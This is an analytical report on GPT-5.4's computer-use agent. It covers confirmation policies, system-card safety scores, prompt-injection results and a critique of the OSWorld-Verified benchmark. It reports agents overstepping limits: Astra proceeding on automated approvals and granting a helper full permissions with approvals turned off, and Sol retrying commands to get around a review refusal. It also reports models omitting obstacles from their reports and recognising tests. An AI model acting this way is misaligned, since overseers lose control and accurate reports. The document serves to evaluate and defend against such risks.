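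Needless confirmation requests also waste time, and OpenAI treats them as a fault. The GPT-5.4 system card includes "Requesting Unnecessary Confirmations" among its tests for deceptive behaviour because OpenAI's earlier research had found this in GPT-5.1 Thinking. OpenAI tells developers that the later GPT-6 Astra is more likely to ask a question when the answer could change the result, and may still stop where a user expects it to make a reasonable assumption and carry on.

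Reversibility seems a better guide to when the model should ask for confirmation than how risky an action sounds. Booking a hotel room with free cancellation could reasonably need less checking than buying a non-refundable train ticket, even if the room costs six times as much. A developer can write that distinction into GPT-5.4's confirmation policy, unless the platform policy requires confirmation for both.

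### How reliably GPT-5.4 asks

OpenAI built a new version of its confirmation test for GPT-5.4 and also ran two earlier models on it. OpenAI repeated the test in its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) and *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026). Higher scores are better, and the maximum is 1.

| Model | Financial transactions | High-stakes communication | General confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
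| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.93 |

GPT-5.4 did no better than GPT-5.2, which OpenAI trained before it changed its approach, so the new training didn't make the model measurably more careful. The training did add the ability to follow different policies, but OpenAI reports no separate score for that. A developer can't tell from these figures whether GPT-5.4 follows an unusual policy, such as the law firm's rule about renaming files, as well as it follows OpenAI's standard one.

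OpenAI rounds the scores to two decimal places, so a perfect 1.00 could be as low as 99.5%. At that rate, if a company used the model to make 10,000 bookings, it would make 50 payments without the required request for confirmation.

The 0.94 is harder to interpret because OpenAI doesn't report how many tasks the test contains or whether an unnecessary confirmation request counts as an error. If 0.94 is the chance that the model decides correctly at each risky step, and the steps are independent, it would get all ten right in a ten-step job only about 54% of the time. This is a rough illustration, since the test may be harder or easier than ordinary work.

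OpenAI described its older test for Operator in more detail. That test had 607 tasks in 20 categories of risky action, and Operator asked for confirmation in 92% of the cases that needed it. An agent that asked before every click would have scored 100%, so the score doesn't measure needless requests. The score also isn't comparable with GPT-5.4's 0.94, which comes from a different test.

The later models score about the same as GPT-5.4. OpenAI gives no margins of error, and differences of one or two hundredths could easily be due to chance.

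### A harder test with and without the policy

OpenAI later tested the effect of a confirmation policy more directly. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes placing models in realistic workplace applications for messaging, email, web browsing, project management and sales. OpenAI designed the tasks to make mistakes easy, with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking files or contacts, and complicated permissions, but every task could be completed safely. It ran each model without the confirmation policy and then with it, and counted how often the model took harmful actions the user hadn't approved.

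| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any misaligned outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data sent where it shouldn't go | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised message to outsiders | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

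For GPT-5.6 Sol, a page of instructions prevented more than half of the harmful outcomes. The instructions worked best on purchases, probably because a payment is easy to recognise. Data leaks fell by much less. An agent can leak a customer list by attaching the wrong spreadsheet to an ordinary email, and a rule about confidential data won't stop it if it has misidentified the file.

Astra gained little from the policy because it already made far fewer mistakes without it. Better model judgement and a good policy can therefore partly replace each other. Still, a 3.0% rate means about one harmful outcome in every 33 of these difficult tasks.

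The experiment also casts doubt on the near-perfect scores in the confirmation test. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.98 on financial transactions in that test, but in this experiment it made unauthorised transactions 7.4% of the time, even with the policy in place. A model that normally asks before paying can still make an unauthorised payment if it mistakes which purchase the user approved. OpenAI published no results for GPT-5.4 on this harder test, but GPT-5.4's confirmation scores were almost the same as Sol's, so its 1.00 probably overstates how safely it would handle payments in confusing circumstances.

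The newest comparison is in OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), says OpenAI found that the two GPT-6.2 models performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, especially those involving agents, but were more likely to omit known obstacles from their reports. That could weaken confirmations, because users usually decide based on the model's own account. For example, a customer might not approve a booking if the agent had mentioned that it couldn't find the cancellation terms.

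GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising when it was being tested. Mowshowitz argues that such tests are becoming more misleading, so similar scores mean that OpenAI is losing ground. His first claim is reasonable, since a model may be more careful when it suspects that someone is checking. But the size of the effect is unknown, and it could vary a lot between an artificial office and a real one.

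### Deleted and overwritten work

A confirmation policy is of little use if the model fails to identify an action as destructive. OpenAI separately tests whether a model preserves the user's changes and avoids accidental damage. GPT-5.4 scored 0.86, compared with 0.76 for GPT-5.2-Codex and 0.88 for GPT-5.3-Codex. According to the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI plants user changes and data where a model could easily overwrite them by accident.

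Another test covers cleaning up after long sessions. Suppose an agent has edited thirty files, the user has meanwhile corrected three of the same files, and the user then wants the agent's changes undone. The agent has to remove its own edits and leave the corrections alone. On tasks of this kind, OpenAI reports these scores:

| Model | Perfect reversion | User work preserved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.09 | 0.18 |
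| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.18 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.52 | 0.57 |

The figures for GPT-5.5 come from OpenAI's later card. GPT-5.4 was much better than the two earlier models at leaving the user's work alone. If the scores are shares of test runs, though, it still lost some of that work in nearly half the runs. OpenAI chose long, difficult sessions, so ordinary clean-up jobs should go better. A developer would still be wise to back up the files before asking GPT-5.4 to undo anything.

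GPT-5.4's score of 0.86 may also depend on OpenAI's instructions. OpenAI disclosed in July that it had tested and deployed earlier models with extra prompts designed to prevent overwriting. It trained GPT-5.6 to work without them, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.83, while GPT-5.5 scored 0.88 in the same comparison. Developers who use GPT-5.4 with only their own instructions may therefore get a lower score than OpenAI published.

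When OpenAI also required the model to complete the task correctly, both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored just 0.44. This combined score is more useful because a model can avoid all damage by doing nothing, but OpenAI hasn't published it for GPT-5.4. The tests also involve files and workspaces, so they provide only indirect evidence about an agent that controls a mouse and might delete the wrong calendar entry.

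### Prompt injection

The rule that on-screen text never counts as permission works only if the model can resist planted instructions. OpenAI tested GPT-5.4 with known attacks placed in the results of function calls and in data from connectors, which link the model to services such as an email account. GPT-5.4 resisted 99.8% of the connector attacks, up from 97.9% for GPT-5.2. It resisted 97.8% of the function-call attacks, down from 99.6% for GPT-5.2, so the number that succeeded rose from about 4 in 1,000 to 22.

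Both sets of attacks came from the same data OpenAI used in training. OpenAI acknowledges that the scores don't show how well the model handles new attacks, which a determined attacker would try. The tests also delivered the attacks through connectors and functions, and the system card has no separate score for instructions the model sees in a screenshot. The function-call result is relevant to developers who return page text through their own harness, but it's weaker evidence about the computer tool.

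OpenAI had given Operator a test closer to computer use, made up of 31 situations in which some earlier version of the model had followed planted instructions. The final model was still susceptible in 23% of them, compared with 62% without any protection. The set was small and contained only known weaknesses, so the 23% can't be compared with GPT-5.4's much better scores.

GPT-5.5 resisted 96.3% of the connector attacks, fewer than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI has since dropped the connector and function-call tests because recent models do too well on them for the scores to be informative.

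Their replacement uses GPT-Red, an OpenAI model trained to find attacks that work. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that about 0.05% of the direct attacks, in which the user tries to override higher-ranking instructions, succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol, as did 3.77% of those hidden in outside content. GPT-Red also attacked an AI-run vending machine in one of OpenAI's offices. The machine's agent offered an item worth more than $100 for 50 cents and cancelled another customer's order.

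GPT-6 Astra did much better. OpenAI reports that it resisted 99.79% of the hidden instructions. An outside company, Gray Swan, tested it on 1,810 attacks that included computer-use scenarios. When attackers had 15 attempts at a scenario, they succeeded at least once 8.5% of the time against Astra and 27.0% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol.

Allowing 15 attempts makes Gray Swan's test more realistic in one respect. Someone who plants instructions on a popular web page reaches every agent that visits it, so even a low success rate per attempt can produce many victims. The published comparison doesn't include GPT-5.4, and the model's 99.8% on familiar attacks is no reason to expect it to match Astra.

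### Limits that the harness enforces

A confirmation policy works only if the model follows it, whereas a limit written into the harness's code still applies when the model misunderstands its instructions or follows instructions from someone else.

The simplest such limit is an allow list, which names the websites the agent may visit and the actions it may take. OpenAI advises developers to block everything else. A travel company could allow only its partner railways and hotels. If a planted instruction then led the agent to take a customer's ID number to another site, the harness would block the page. But an allow list doesn't stop the agent from booking the wrong hotel on a permitted site.

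For that, the developer can have the harness hold back the action itself. If the agent pays through a function that the developer wrote, the function can check whether the customer has pressed an "Approve" button for that exact amount. This takes more work with the computer tool, because the harness may receive only a click at certain coordinates. It then has to identify the button at that spot, or block the payment page until the customer approves.

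An experiment by the UK's AI Security Institute, described in OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra card, shows why approval should be recorded outside the model. The institute gave Astra difficult cybersecurity challenges in a simulated environment. Astra tried to get the user's permission for certain actions in 81% of cases, but in 27% it went ahead after receiving only automated messages. In some runs, its reasoning showed that it had recognised the messages as automated. This setting was much more extreme than booking a hotel, but a harness that waited for a real button press would have stopped those actions.

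Isolation limits what the agent can damage or reveal if the other safeguards fail. OpenAI recommends using a separate browser or virtual machine and, where possible, switching off browser extensions and access to local files. It also tells developers to start the browser without the host computer's environment variables, the settings that programs inherit when they start. These often include passwords and API keys that a booking agent doesn't need and an attacker could steal.

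Harness limits can have gaps too. In Codex's Auto-review feature, a second model checks certain commands and blocks unsafe ones. OpenAI tested what agents did after such a refusal. At its highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the refusal in 5% of runs, mostly by trying a similar command again. In 0.3% it exploited holes in a badly configured review system. GPT-6 Astra did neither. When the environment gave a warning, such as an "access denied" error, Sol looked for another way to finish the task in 64% of runs and Astra did so in 19%. Most of these situations were low-stakes, and OpenAI had turned off its other safeguards.

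Astra also loosened the controls itself in one simulated coding task. The user wanted an hourly helper to monitor and fix failing code checks. Without asking, Astra gave the helper every available permission and turned off the requirement to approve each action. Approval settings therefore belong where the agent can't edit them. The developer also has to apply any allow list to the whole virtual machine. If the list covers only the browser, an agent that can run scripts may still reach a blocked site through its own connection.

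## What does OSWorld-Verified test, and how is a task scored?

OSWorld-Verified is a set of 369 small tasks on a simulated Linux desktop, such as adding page numbers to a document or exporting a spreadsheet. For each task, the agent receives an instruction and a virtual machine with the necessary files and programs. It works until it declares the task finished or impossible, or reaches its step limit. A scoring program then examines the machine and usually awards 1 or 0. The agent's success rate is its average score over all the tasks, so GPT-5.4's 75.0% means it completed about three in four.

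The XLANG Lab at the University of Hong Kong and several partners released the original test, OSWorld, in April 2024. *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes the test's design. In July 2025, the lab corrected many of the tasks and renamed the test OSWorld-Verified, but kept the same design.

### The tasks

The tasks use Ubuntu, a version of Linux, and eight common applications. The 2024 version divided them like this:

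| Application | Purpose | Tasks | Of which impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| LibreOffice Calc | Spreadsheets | 47 | 1 |
| LibreOffice Impress | Presentations | 47 | 0 |
| Chrome | Web browsing | 46 | 3 |
| GIMP | Image editing | 26 | 10 |
| Ubuntu itself | Settings, files, typed commands | 24 | 5 |
| LibreOffice Writer | Documents | 23 | 1 |
| VS Code | Programming | 23 | 5 |
| VLC | Video and music | 17 | 3 |
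| Thunderbird | Email | 15 | 1 |
| Several applications together | Mixed | 101 | 1 |

Xie and colleagues chose Linux because its programs are mostly free to copy and easy to inspect, while Windows and macOS raised copyright problems. Epoch AI, a research group that reviewed the test, doubts it matters much that few offices run LibreOffice on Ubuntu. If AI companies train their agents mainly on more popular software, the agents may even be better at using that software than their OSWorld scores suggest.

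Nine computer science students spent about 1,800 hours building the tasks. They adapted 84 from older tests but took most from forums, tutorials and videos, so many of the instructions resemble real requests for help. In one, a user reading lecture notes in a PDF wants to pause a music video from the keyboard without leaving the PDF.

Most of the tasks are short. The median task takes six actions, such as clicks and key presses, according to a count that Epoch AI cites. A typical task is to fill the background layer of an open image with green. One of the longest, at 104 actions, is to mark a set of multiple-choice exams and enter the detailed scores in a spreadsheet. Only about 12% of tasks need more than 20 actions, so long tasks have little effect on the overall score.

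Eight tasks use Google Drive and often fail to start because of account or network problems. The *OSWorld* website lets teams set these up by hand or leave them out, so published scores may cover 369 tasks or 361. An agent that scored 75.0% on 361 tasks would score between 73.4% and 75.5% on all 369, depending on how many of the other eight it passed.

Inspect Evals' version of *OSWorld*, which the UK's AI Security Institute publishes, supports only 246 of the tasks, so its results aren't directly comparable with those from the full set.

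### One task from start to finish

One task begins with a presentation open in LibreOffice Impress and the instruction "Make a duplicate of the last two slides for me, please."

According to OSWorld's documentation, each task has a file that contains the instruction, the commands for preparing the machine and the scoring method. With simplified contents and invented file names, the file for this task might look like this:

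```json
{
  "instruction": "Make a duplicate of the last two slides for me, please.",
  "config": ["download talk.pptx", "open talk.pptx"],
  "evaluator": {
    "postconfig": ["save talk.pptx"],
    "func": "compare_pptx_files",
    "result": "talk.pptx",
    "expected": "talk_gold.pptx"
  }
}
```

OSWorld first restores the virtual machine to a saved state, then runs the `config` commands to download the presentation and open it. The agent receives the instruction and a screenshot. If there are ten slides, the agent might click slide 9 in the list on the left, hold Shift and click slide 10, then choose "Duplicate Slide" from a menu. OSWorld performs the clicks with PyAutoGUI and returns a new screenshot after each turn. Once the agent can see twelve slides, it returns the special action DONE.

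OSWorld can press Ctrl+S before scoring in case the agent hasn't saved the presentation. It then copies the presentation out of the virtual machine and runs the function named under `func`, which compares the slides with those in a reference file that the test's makers prepared. If the slides match, the agent gets a score of 1.

Scoring against a single reference file can be unfair when a request has several reasonable results. Duplicating slides 9 and 10 together could give the order 9, 10, 9, 10, while duplicating them one at a time could give 9, 9, 10, 10. The user might be happy with either. OSWorld can accept a match with any of several reference files, but the task's designers have to think of the alternatives first.

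Presentations are fairly easy to compare, but other tasks need different checks, and the original test had 134 scoring functions. When a user wants to remove Amazon's tracking data, for example, OSWorld checks that the browser's Amazon cookies are gone. To check an email that the agent has written but not sent, it reads the accessibility tree, a structured description of the screen that screen readers also use. In another task, the agent has to save a web page as a PDF without margins. OSWorld makes its own PDF from the same live page and compares the two.

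### Only the result counts

An OSWorld score doesn't depend on how the agent reached the result. An agent that opens four wrong menus before it finds "Duplicate Slide" still gets 1. An agent that duplicates the slides and also deletes an unrelated file would probably get 1 too, because the function checks only the presentation. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that their scoring does little to account for unnecessary damage, and that they found no efficient way to detect it. A high success rate therefore isn't evidence that an agent asks before risky actions or leaves other files alone.

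This approach can also miss a disregarded instruction. In one task, the user asks the agent to use GIMP to cut a two-second section from a video. Xie and colleagues saw an agent instead use ffmpeg, a video program that runs on typed commands. A check of the finished video wouldn't reveal that the agent had used a different program, though a user who only wants the clip may not mind.

Some functions award partial credit. Since the revision, the function that compares Word documents can return a score between 0 and 1, and the one for e-books averages its checks instead of multiplying them. If nine checks score 1 and the tenth scores 0, the result is now 0.9 instead of 0. Partial scores are uncommon enough that *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), the lab's paper on a successor with longer tasks, describes the original scoring simply as pass or fail.

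The 30 impossible tasks come from users who wanted a feature that a program had dropped or never had. The agent passes these tasks by returning an action called FAIL. An agent that returned FAIL every time would score 8.1%, more than 21 of the 26 combinations of model and input that Xie and colleagues first tested. Guessing can't explain much of a 75% score. Recognising that a feature doesn't exist is also useful, since it can save the user from a long search or a faked result.

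### The July 2025 revision

The makers had checked the tasks in four rounds before the first release, but companies and researchers who used the test still reported about 300 problems. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) describes how about ten people spent roughly two months correcting them. These are some of the main kinds:

| Problem | Example | How the lab handled such cases |
|---|---|---|
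| Changed website | speedtest.net removed a file export that one task required | Updated the scoring for new page structures, or checked the page's address instead |
| Blocked access | SeatGeek, a ticket site, turned away automated visitors | Switched to Ticketek, a similar site |
| Ambiguous wording | A user wants two CSV files joined but doesn't mention what to do with the header rows | Accepted every valid way of joining them |
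| Over-strict scoring | A user wants two paragraphs double-spaced, and the agent may or may not change the empty line between them | Accepted both results |
| Unreliable preparation | OSWorld tried to move the cursor to the ninth line before the document had finished loading | Made the preparation wait for the program |
| Task wrongly marked impossible | An extension could change VS Code's background, though its built-in settings couldn't | Added limits such as "using only built-in features" where needed |

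XLANG Lab reports that it mostly changed the scoring functions and left the instructions alone, to keep scores as comparable as possible. Epoch AI describes a broader revision that also changed most of the instructions. XLANG Lab advises users of the new version to compare their scores only with other results from that version.

The companies that reported problems included OpenAI and Anthropic, whose own agents take the test. A company has more reason to report its agent's correct answer being marked wrong than a wrong answer being marked correct, so the corrections may have raised scores more often than they lowered them, even if each one was fair.

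Teams previously ran the test on their own machines, and a slow computer could affect the result. According to XLANG Lab, some teams also modified tasks to get higher scores. The lab therefore set up a shared system on Amazon's cloud service, which can run 50 virtual machines at once and cuts a test from more than ten hours to under one.

To get a verified result, a team gives XLANG Lab its agent's code and lets the lab run it. The model can stay private behind an API. Trusted institutions can instead submit records of their own runs. Other teams can test their agents privately, and the website lists self-reported results separately. "Verified" in the test's name refers to the corrected tasks, and the lab hasn't necessarily checked every published score. GPT-5.4's 75.0%, for instance, comes from OpenAI's own announcement.

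### How much of the test needs a mouse?

Epoch AI reviewed the revised test when the best agents scored almost 70%. One reviewer judged whether an agent could do each task without the graphical interface and whether the task contained a serious error. A second reviewer checked a random sample, and most of the published percentages reflect how often the two agreed. The figures are estimates based on reading the tasks, so they don't show whether agents usually use the graphical interface.

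About 15% of the tasks (54 of 361) can be done entirely by typing commands in a terminal. In one, LibreOffice Writer has frozen and the user asks the agent to close it from the command line. In another, the user wants to install a VS Code extension from a file, which takes either one command or several clicks.

For a further 30%, an agent can replace much of the clicking with terminal commands and Python scripts. Many of these are spreadsheet tasks. In one, the user wants every blank cell between B1 and E30 to take the value of the cell above it. Someone using the mouse might copy and paste dozens of times. An agent could find out which spreadsheet is open and run something like this:

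```python
import openpyxl

book = openpyxl.load_workbook("sales.xlsx")
sheet = book.active
for row in sheet["B2:E30"]:
    for cell in row:
        if cell.value is None:
            cell.value = sheet.cell(cell.row - 1, cell.column).value
book.save("sales.xlsx")
```

The agent never has to find a cell on the screen, though it may have to reload the file in LibreOffice afterward, because saving the old copy still open there could overwrite the changes.

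An agent can do this without a code tool, since it can open a terminal with the mouse and type. Epoch AI found that Claude Sonnet 4, running without a code tool, had installed openpyxl for a task that involved collecting contact details in a table. Epoch AI didn't measure how often agents do this.

A later experiment suggests that scripts can complete more OSWorld tasks than Epoch AI estimated. *WeaveBench* (2026), a paper about another test of computer-use agents, compares two GPT-5.5 agents on OSWorld. One used commands and code and couldn't see the screen, while the other used only screenshots, the mouse and the keyboard. The code agent passed 79.1% of the tasks and averaged 14.3 turns, while the visual agent passed 77.3% and averaged 29.0.

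The small lead is less reliable than the saving in turns. The researchers used an AI judge instead of OSWorld's scoring programs, so neither percentage is comparable with GPT-5.4's 75.0%. The judge could also miss a visual agent's correct refusal of an impossible task. The code agent's biggest lead, only four tasks, was in GIMP, where 10 of the 26 tasks are impossible. In Writer, the visual agent scored higher, 87.0% to 78.3%. Still, a model that can't see the screen can clearly do most of the test.

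It may be reasonable to let a model complete some tasks with a script. Xie and colleagues designed OSWorld to include typed commands as well as clicks, and people who can write scripts often use them for repetitive work. A user who wants blank spreadsheet cells filled probably cares only that the values are right. A test that banned scripts would also leave out part of what GPT-5.4 can do.

A model can improve its OSWorld score by becoming better at Python, without reading a screen any more accurately, so the score is not a reliable measure of how well an agent can click. A company whose old booking system has no files to edit and accepts no commands would need results from tasks that can only be done through the graphical interface, or its own trial, to judge whether an agent could operate that system.

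### Errors and ambiguous instructions

Epoch AI found serious errors in about 10% of the tasks, which it considers normal for an AI test. Some errors make a task too hard. In one task, a user wants to see hire cars available in Boston from the 10th to the 11th of next month, but the scoring function also requires noon as the time for both days, which the user never mentioned. In another, the reference file gives 24.93 as the answer to a calculation, but Epoch AI got 25.27 when it checked.

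Other errors make a task too easy. A user whose spreadsheet is zoomed to 260% asks the agent to zoom out a little, but the function checks only that the zoom level has fallen. An agent could pass by shrinking the cells to an unreadable 10%.

Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, looked for scoring errors in 57 actual runs that OSWorld-Verified had scored as failures, 19 from each of three agents. Two AI models judged every run from its screenshots and recorded actions. Two groups of people then reviewed all the runs on which the models disagreed and some on which they agreed.

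In eight of the 57 failed runs, the agent found a correct solution that the scoring function rejected. Two more runs failed because the task was broken. In one of them, the user wanted to see the battery percentage, but the virtual machine had no battery information. These ten runs are 17.5% of the failures, although with so few runs the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 29%.

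An agent that scores 75% would lose about 3.5 points to wrongly rejected solutions at the rate Dong and colleagues found. Its real score could still be below 78.5%, because they didn't check whether any successes had been wrongly accepted. *WeaveBench* reports that its judge found both wrongly rejected and wrongly accepted solutions, including GIMP tasks where OSWorld had accepted an image that the agent hadn't changed.

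The rate may also differ for stronger agents. An agent that scores 75% fails about 90 of the 361 tasks. If it failed all of the roughly 36 faulty tasks, they would make up 40% of its failures. The real share is probably lower, because tasks with lax checks are easier to pass, but it should tend to grow as agents solve more of the sound tasks. A perfect agent might therefore score somewhat below 100%.

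Ambiguous wording affects more tasks than errors do, though Epoch AI couldn't estimate how many. In one task, the user asks the agent to "align" the first text box on three slides to the right, centre and left. This could mean moving the box or aligning the text inside it. On two of the slides, several boxes form a group, so it's unclear which objects the user means. One Epoch AI author thought the task was hopelessly unclear, while the other correctly guessed that only the text in the top box should be aligned.

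When an instruction is vague, the agent has to guess what the test's makers had in mind, and it has no user to ask. It can click perfectly and still fail because it chose another sensible interpretation. Real users also give vague instructions, so guessing well has some value as a skill. But small differences between agents' scores may partly reflect how familiar each agent is with the usual conventions for slides and documents.

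### Tasks that keep changing

About 10% of the tasks depend on live websites. In one, the user asks for the cheapest hotel in New York for two adults next weekend, and the scoring function checks for particular elements at exact positions in TripAdvisor's page structure. If TripAdvisor redesigns the page, every agent may fail, even those that previously passed. OSWorld labels each task with a low, medium or high chance of such changes.

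XLANG Lab has also continued to edit the test. Epoch AI found that more than 10% of the instructions had changed since the July 2025 revision, which is unusual for a test with a supposedly fixed set of tasks. Correcting an impossible task is sensible, but it can make a newer model look more capable than an older one that was tested on the harder version. The name "OSWorld-Verified" doesn't identify the version, so a reader also needs the date of the run or the version of the task files.

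These changes matter much less for large score differences than for small ones. If a tenth of the instructions changed, and a model went from failing all of those tasks to passing them all, its score would rise by about 10 points. That alone couldn't explain the 27.7-point gap between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. But the changes could explain a lead of two or three points, unless the same team ran both agents on the same version at about the same time.

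## How does 75.0% compare with earlier and later agents?

GPT-5.4's 75.0% was half a percentage point higher than the best earlier score on OSWorld-Verified's official board or in Anthropic's announcements. Other agents passed it in April 2026, and by August the best single model on the board had reached 86.0%. The best agentic framework, a system that arranges one or more models in a fixed workflow, had reached 90.2%.

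Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic reported some of these scores from tests of their own models. Others come from XLANG Lab's official board of verified results, as copied in Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard*, dated 7 August 2026. "Code" means that the agent could run code as well as click and type.

| Date | Agent | Developer's figure | Test makers' figure | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
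| April 2024 | Best of the first models tested | – | 12.24% | Original OSWorld |
| January 2025 | OpenAI's Computer-Using Agent | 38.1% | – | Original OSWorld |
| July 2025 | OpenAI's computer-use-preview | – | 31.3% | 50 steps |
| August 2025 | CoACT-1 | – | 60.8% | 150 steps, code |
| October 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 61.4% | 62.9% | 100 steps on the board |
| December 2025 | Agent S3 with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 | – | 72.6% | 100 steps, code, ten attempts per task |
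| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | 64.7% | – | Step limit unpublished |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 72.7% | – | 100 steps, average of five runs |
| 25 February 2026 | HIPPO Agent with Claude Opus 4.5 | – | 74.5% | 100 steps, code |
| 5 March 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex, new figure | 74.0% | – | Original image resolution |
| 5 March 2026 | GPT-5.4 | 75.0% | – | Step limit unpublished |

The first two rows aren't strictly comparable with the rest, because XLANG Lab corrected the test in July 2025. Two models have scores from before and after the correction. Claude 3.7 Sonnet rose from 28.0% in Anthropic's announcement to 35.8% on the board, while OpenAI's agent fell from 38.1% to 31.3%. The corrections may not be the only reason for these changes, because XLANG Lab tested the models with its own harnesses, based partly on the companies' published examples.

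Long-term comparisons often ignore the change from the original OSWorld to OSWorld-Verified. VentureBeat reported that Anthropic's Sonnet models had improved nearly fivefold in 16 months, from 14.9% to 72.5%. Anthropic notes that its scores before Sonnet 4.5 come from the original OSWorld. The models clearly improved a great deal, but the exact multiple doesn't mean much because the two scores come from different versions of the test.

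### Was GPT-5.4 state of the art?

OpenAI called the 75.0% "state-of-the-art", and it was the highest published score at the time. The closest competitor was Lenovo's HIPPO Agent, which had reached 74.5% eight days earlier, a difference of about two of the test's 361 tasks. GPT-5.4 led Claude Opus 4.6 by 2.3 points, or about eight tasks.

HIPPO is a framework built around Claude Opus 4.5, and it can run code. OpenAI describes OSWorld-Verified as a test of working through screenshots, mouse and keyboard, so GPT-5.4 probably took it without a separate code tool, although OpenAI doesn't say so directly. If so, other single models are a better comparison than HIPPO. The best single model on the leaderboard at the time, among those restricted to the graphical interface, was Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with 63.3%.

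The board made GPT-5.4's lead look bigger than it was because it had no result for Claude Opus 4.6. Claude Sonnet 4.6 appeared on the board on 8 March with 72.1%. Among single models, then, OpenAI was probably two or three points ahead of Anthropic, if both companies tested under similar conditions.

### The rise from 47.3%

OpenAI's announcement compares GPT-5.4's 75.0% with 47.3% for GPT-5.2, a gain of 27.7 points. Only a month earlier, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex* (2026) had given GPT-5.2 a much lower score:

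| Model | OpenAI's figure, 5 February | OpenAI's figure, 5 March | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 37.9% | 47.3% | +9.4 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 64.7% | 74.0% | +9.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | – | 75.0% | – |

GPT-5.3-Codex's score rose from 64.7% in February to 74.0%. According to a footnote, this gain of 9.3 points, or about 34 tasks, came from the "original" image setting. GPT-5.4's 75.0% is one point above the newer score and about ten points above the February one.

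OpenAI doesn't explain why GPT-5.2's score also rose. It most likely retested GPT-5.2 with the same image setting, since the two models gained almost the same amount. In that case, the setting helped both GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 and explains little of the gap between them. Of the 27.7-point improvement, 26.7 points would have come with GPT-5.3-Codex.

But OpenAI attached its footnote only to GPT-5.3-Codex. GPT-5.2 may have taken the March test with reduced screenshots and improved for another reason, such as a better harness. In that case, the 27.7 points would include the benefit of sharper images. If that benefit was also 9.3 points for GPT-5.4, the other 18.4 points would come from the model and everything else.

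Subtracting 9.3 isn't really safe either, because better images don't help every model equally. They may greatly help a model that plans well but misses small buttons, but they won't help one that chooses the wrong menu.

Suppose an old model scores 45% with reduced images and 47% with full ones, while a new model scores 65% and 75%. Moving from the old model with reduced images to the new model with full ones adds 30 points. If the developer changes the model first, the model adds 20 points and the images add 10. In the opposite order, the images add 2 and the model adds 28. Both calculations are correct, so there is no single figure for the images' share.

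The 27.7-point gain from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 can't be divided between the change of model and any change in screenshot resolution, because OpenAI has published only one March score for each model and hasn't said which image setting either used. Separating the two effects would require four scores, with each model tested on both reduced and full-resolution screenshots.

The 9.3 points still matter to a developer choosing between agents. OpenAI gained them with the same model by changing how the API handled screenshots, and they are more than GPT-5.4's lead over any of its closest competitors.

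### How many steps?

The step limit is the number of turns an agent may take before the test ends the task. Someone who opens the wrong menu can close it and try another, but an agent on its last step can't. XLANG Lab tested several agents with different limits:

| Agent | 15 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 9.1% | 17.2% | 23.0% |
| computer-use-preview | 26.0% | 31.3% | 30.5% |
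| Claude Sonnet 4 | 31.2% | 43.9% | 41.4% |
| CoACT-1 | 39.8% | 56.4% | 59.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.9% | 58.1% | 62.9% |

OpenAI's o3, a general reasoning model from 2025, scored two and a half times as high with 100 steps as with 15. Since the median task takes only about six actions, o3 probably spent many of its steps recovering from mistakes.

Extra steps help less as the limit rises. CoACT-1 gained 16.6 points when its limit rose from 15 to 50 steps, 3.5 points from 50 to 100, and less than one point from 100 to 150. Two of the agents in the table scored slightly lower with 100 steps than with 50. More steps shouldn't make an agent much worse, so those drops are probably chance.

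The amount of work in a step can also vary. The GBOX Agent framework scored 64.2% with a limit of 15 steps, more than Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored with 100. GPT-5.4 can return a batch of actions in one turn, so a limit of 100 turns could allow it hundreds of clicks. A limit of 100 steps is much stricter if the harness counts every click as a step.

### Several attempts at the same task

Agent S3, from the company Simular, can attempt each task several times and choose one attempt as its result. Using GPT-5, it averaged 62.6% with one attempt per task and scored 69.9% with ten, a gain of 7.3 points, or about 26 tasks.

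The 72.6% in the first table also comes from ten attempts, using both Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. With one attempt and Claude Opus 4.5 alone, Agent S3 averaged 66.0%. Some of the difference may come from adding GPT-5, so this comparison shows the effect of extra attempts less clearly than the one above.

An agent can easily make ten attempts at a test task, because each can start with a fresh copy of the virtual machine. Repeated attempts also make sense for some real jobs, such as reformatting a document, because the user can keep the best version. But for tasks with lasting consequences, such as booking a train, an agent can't make ten attempts and keep the best, so the single-attempt score is the useful one.

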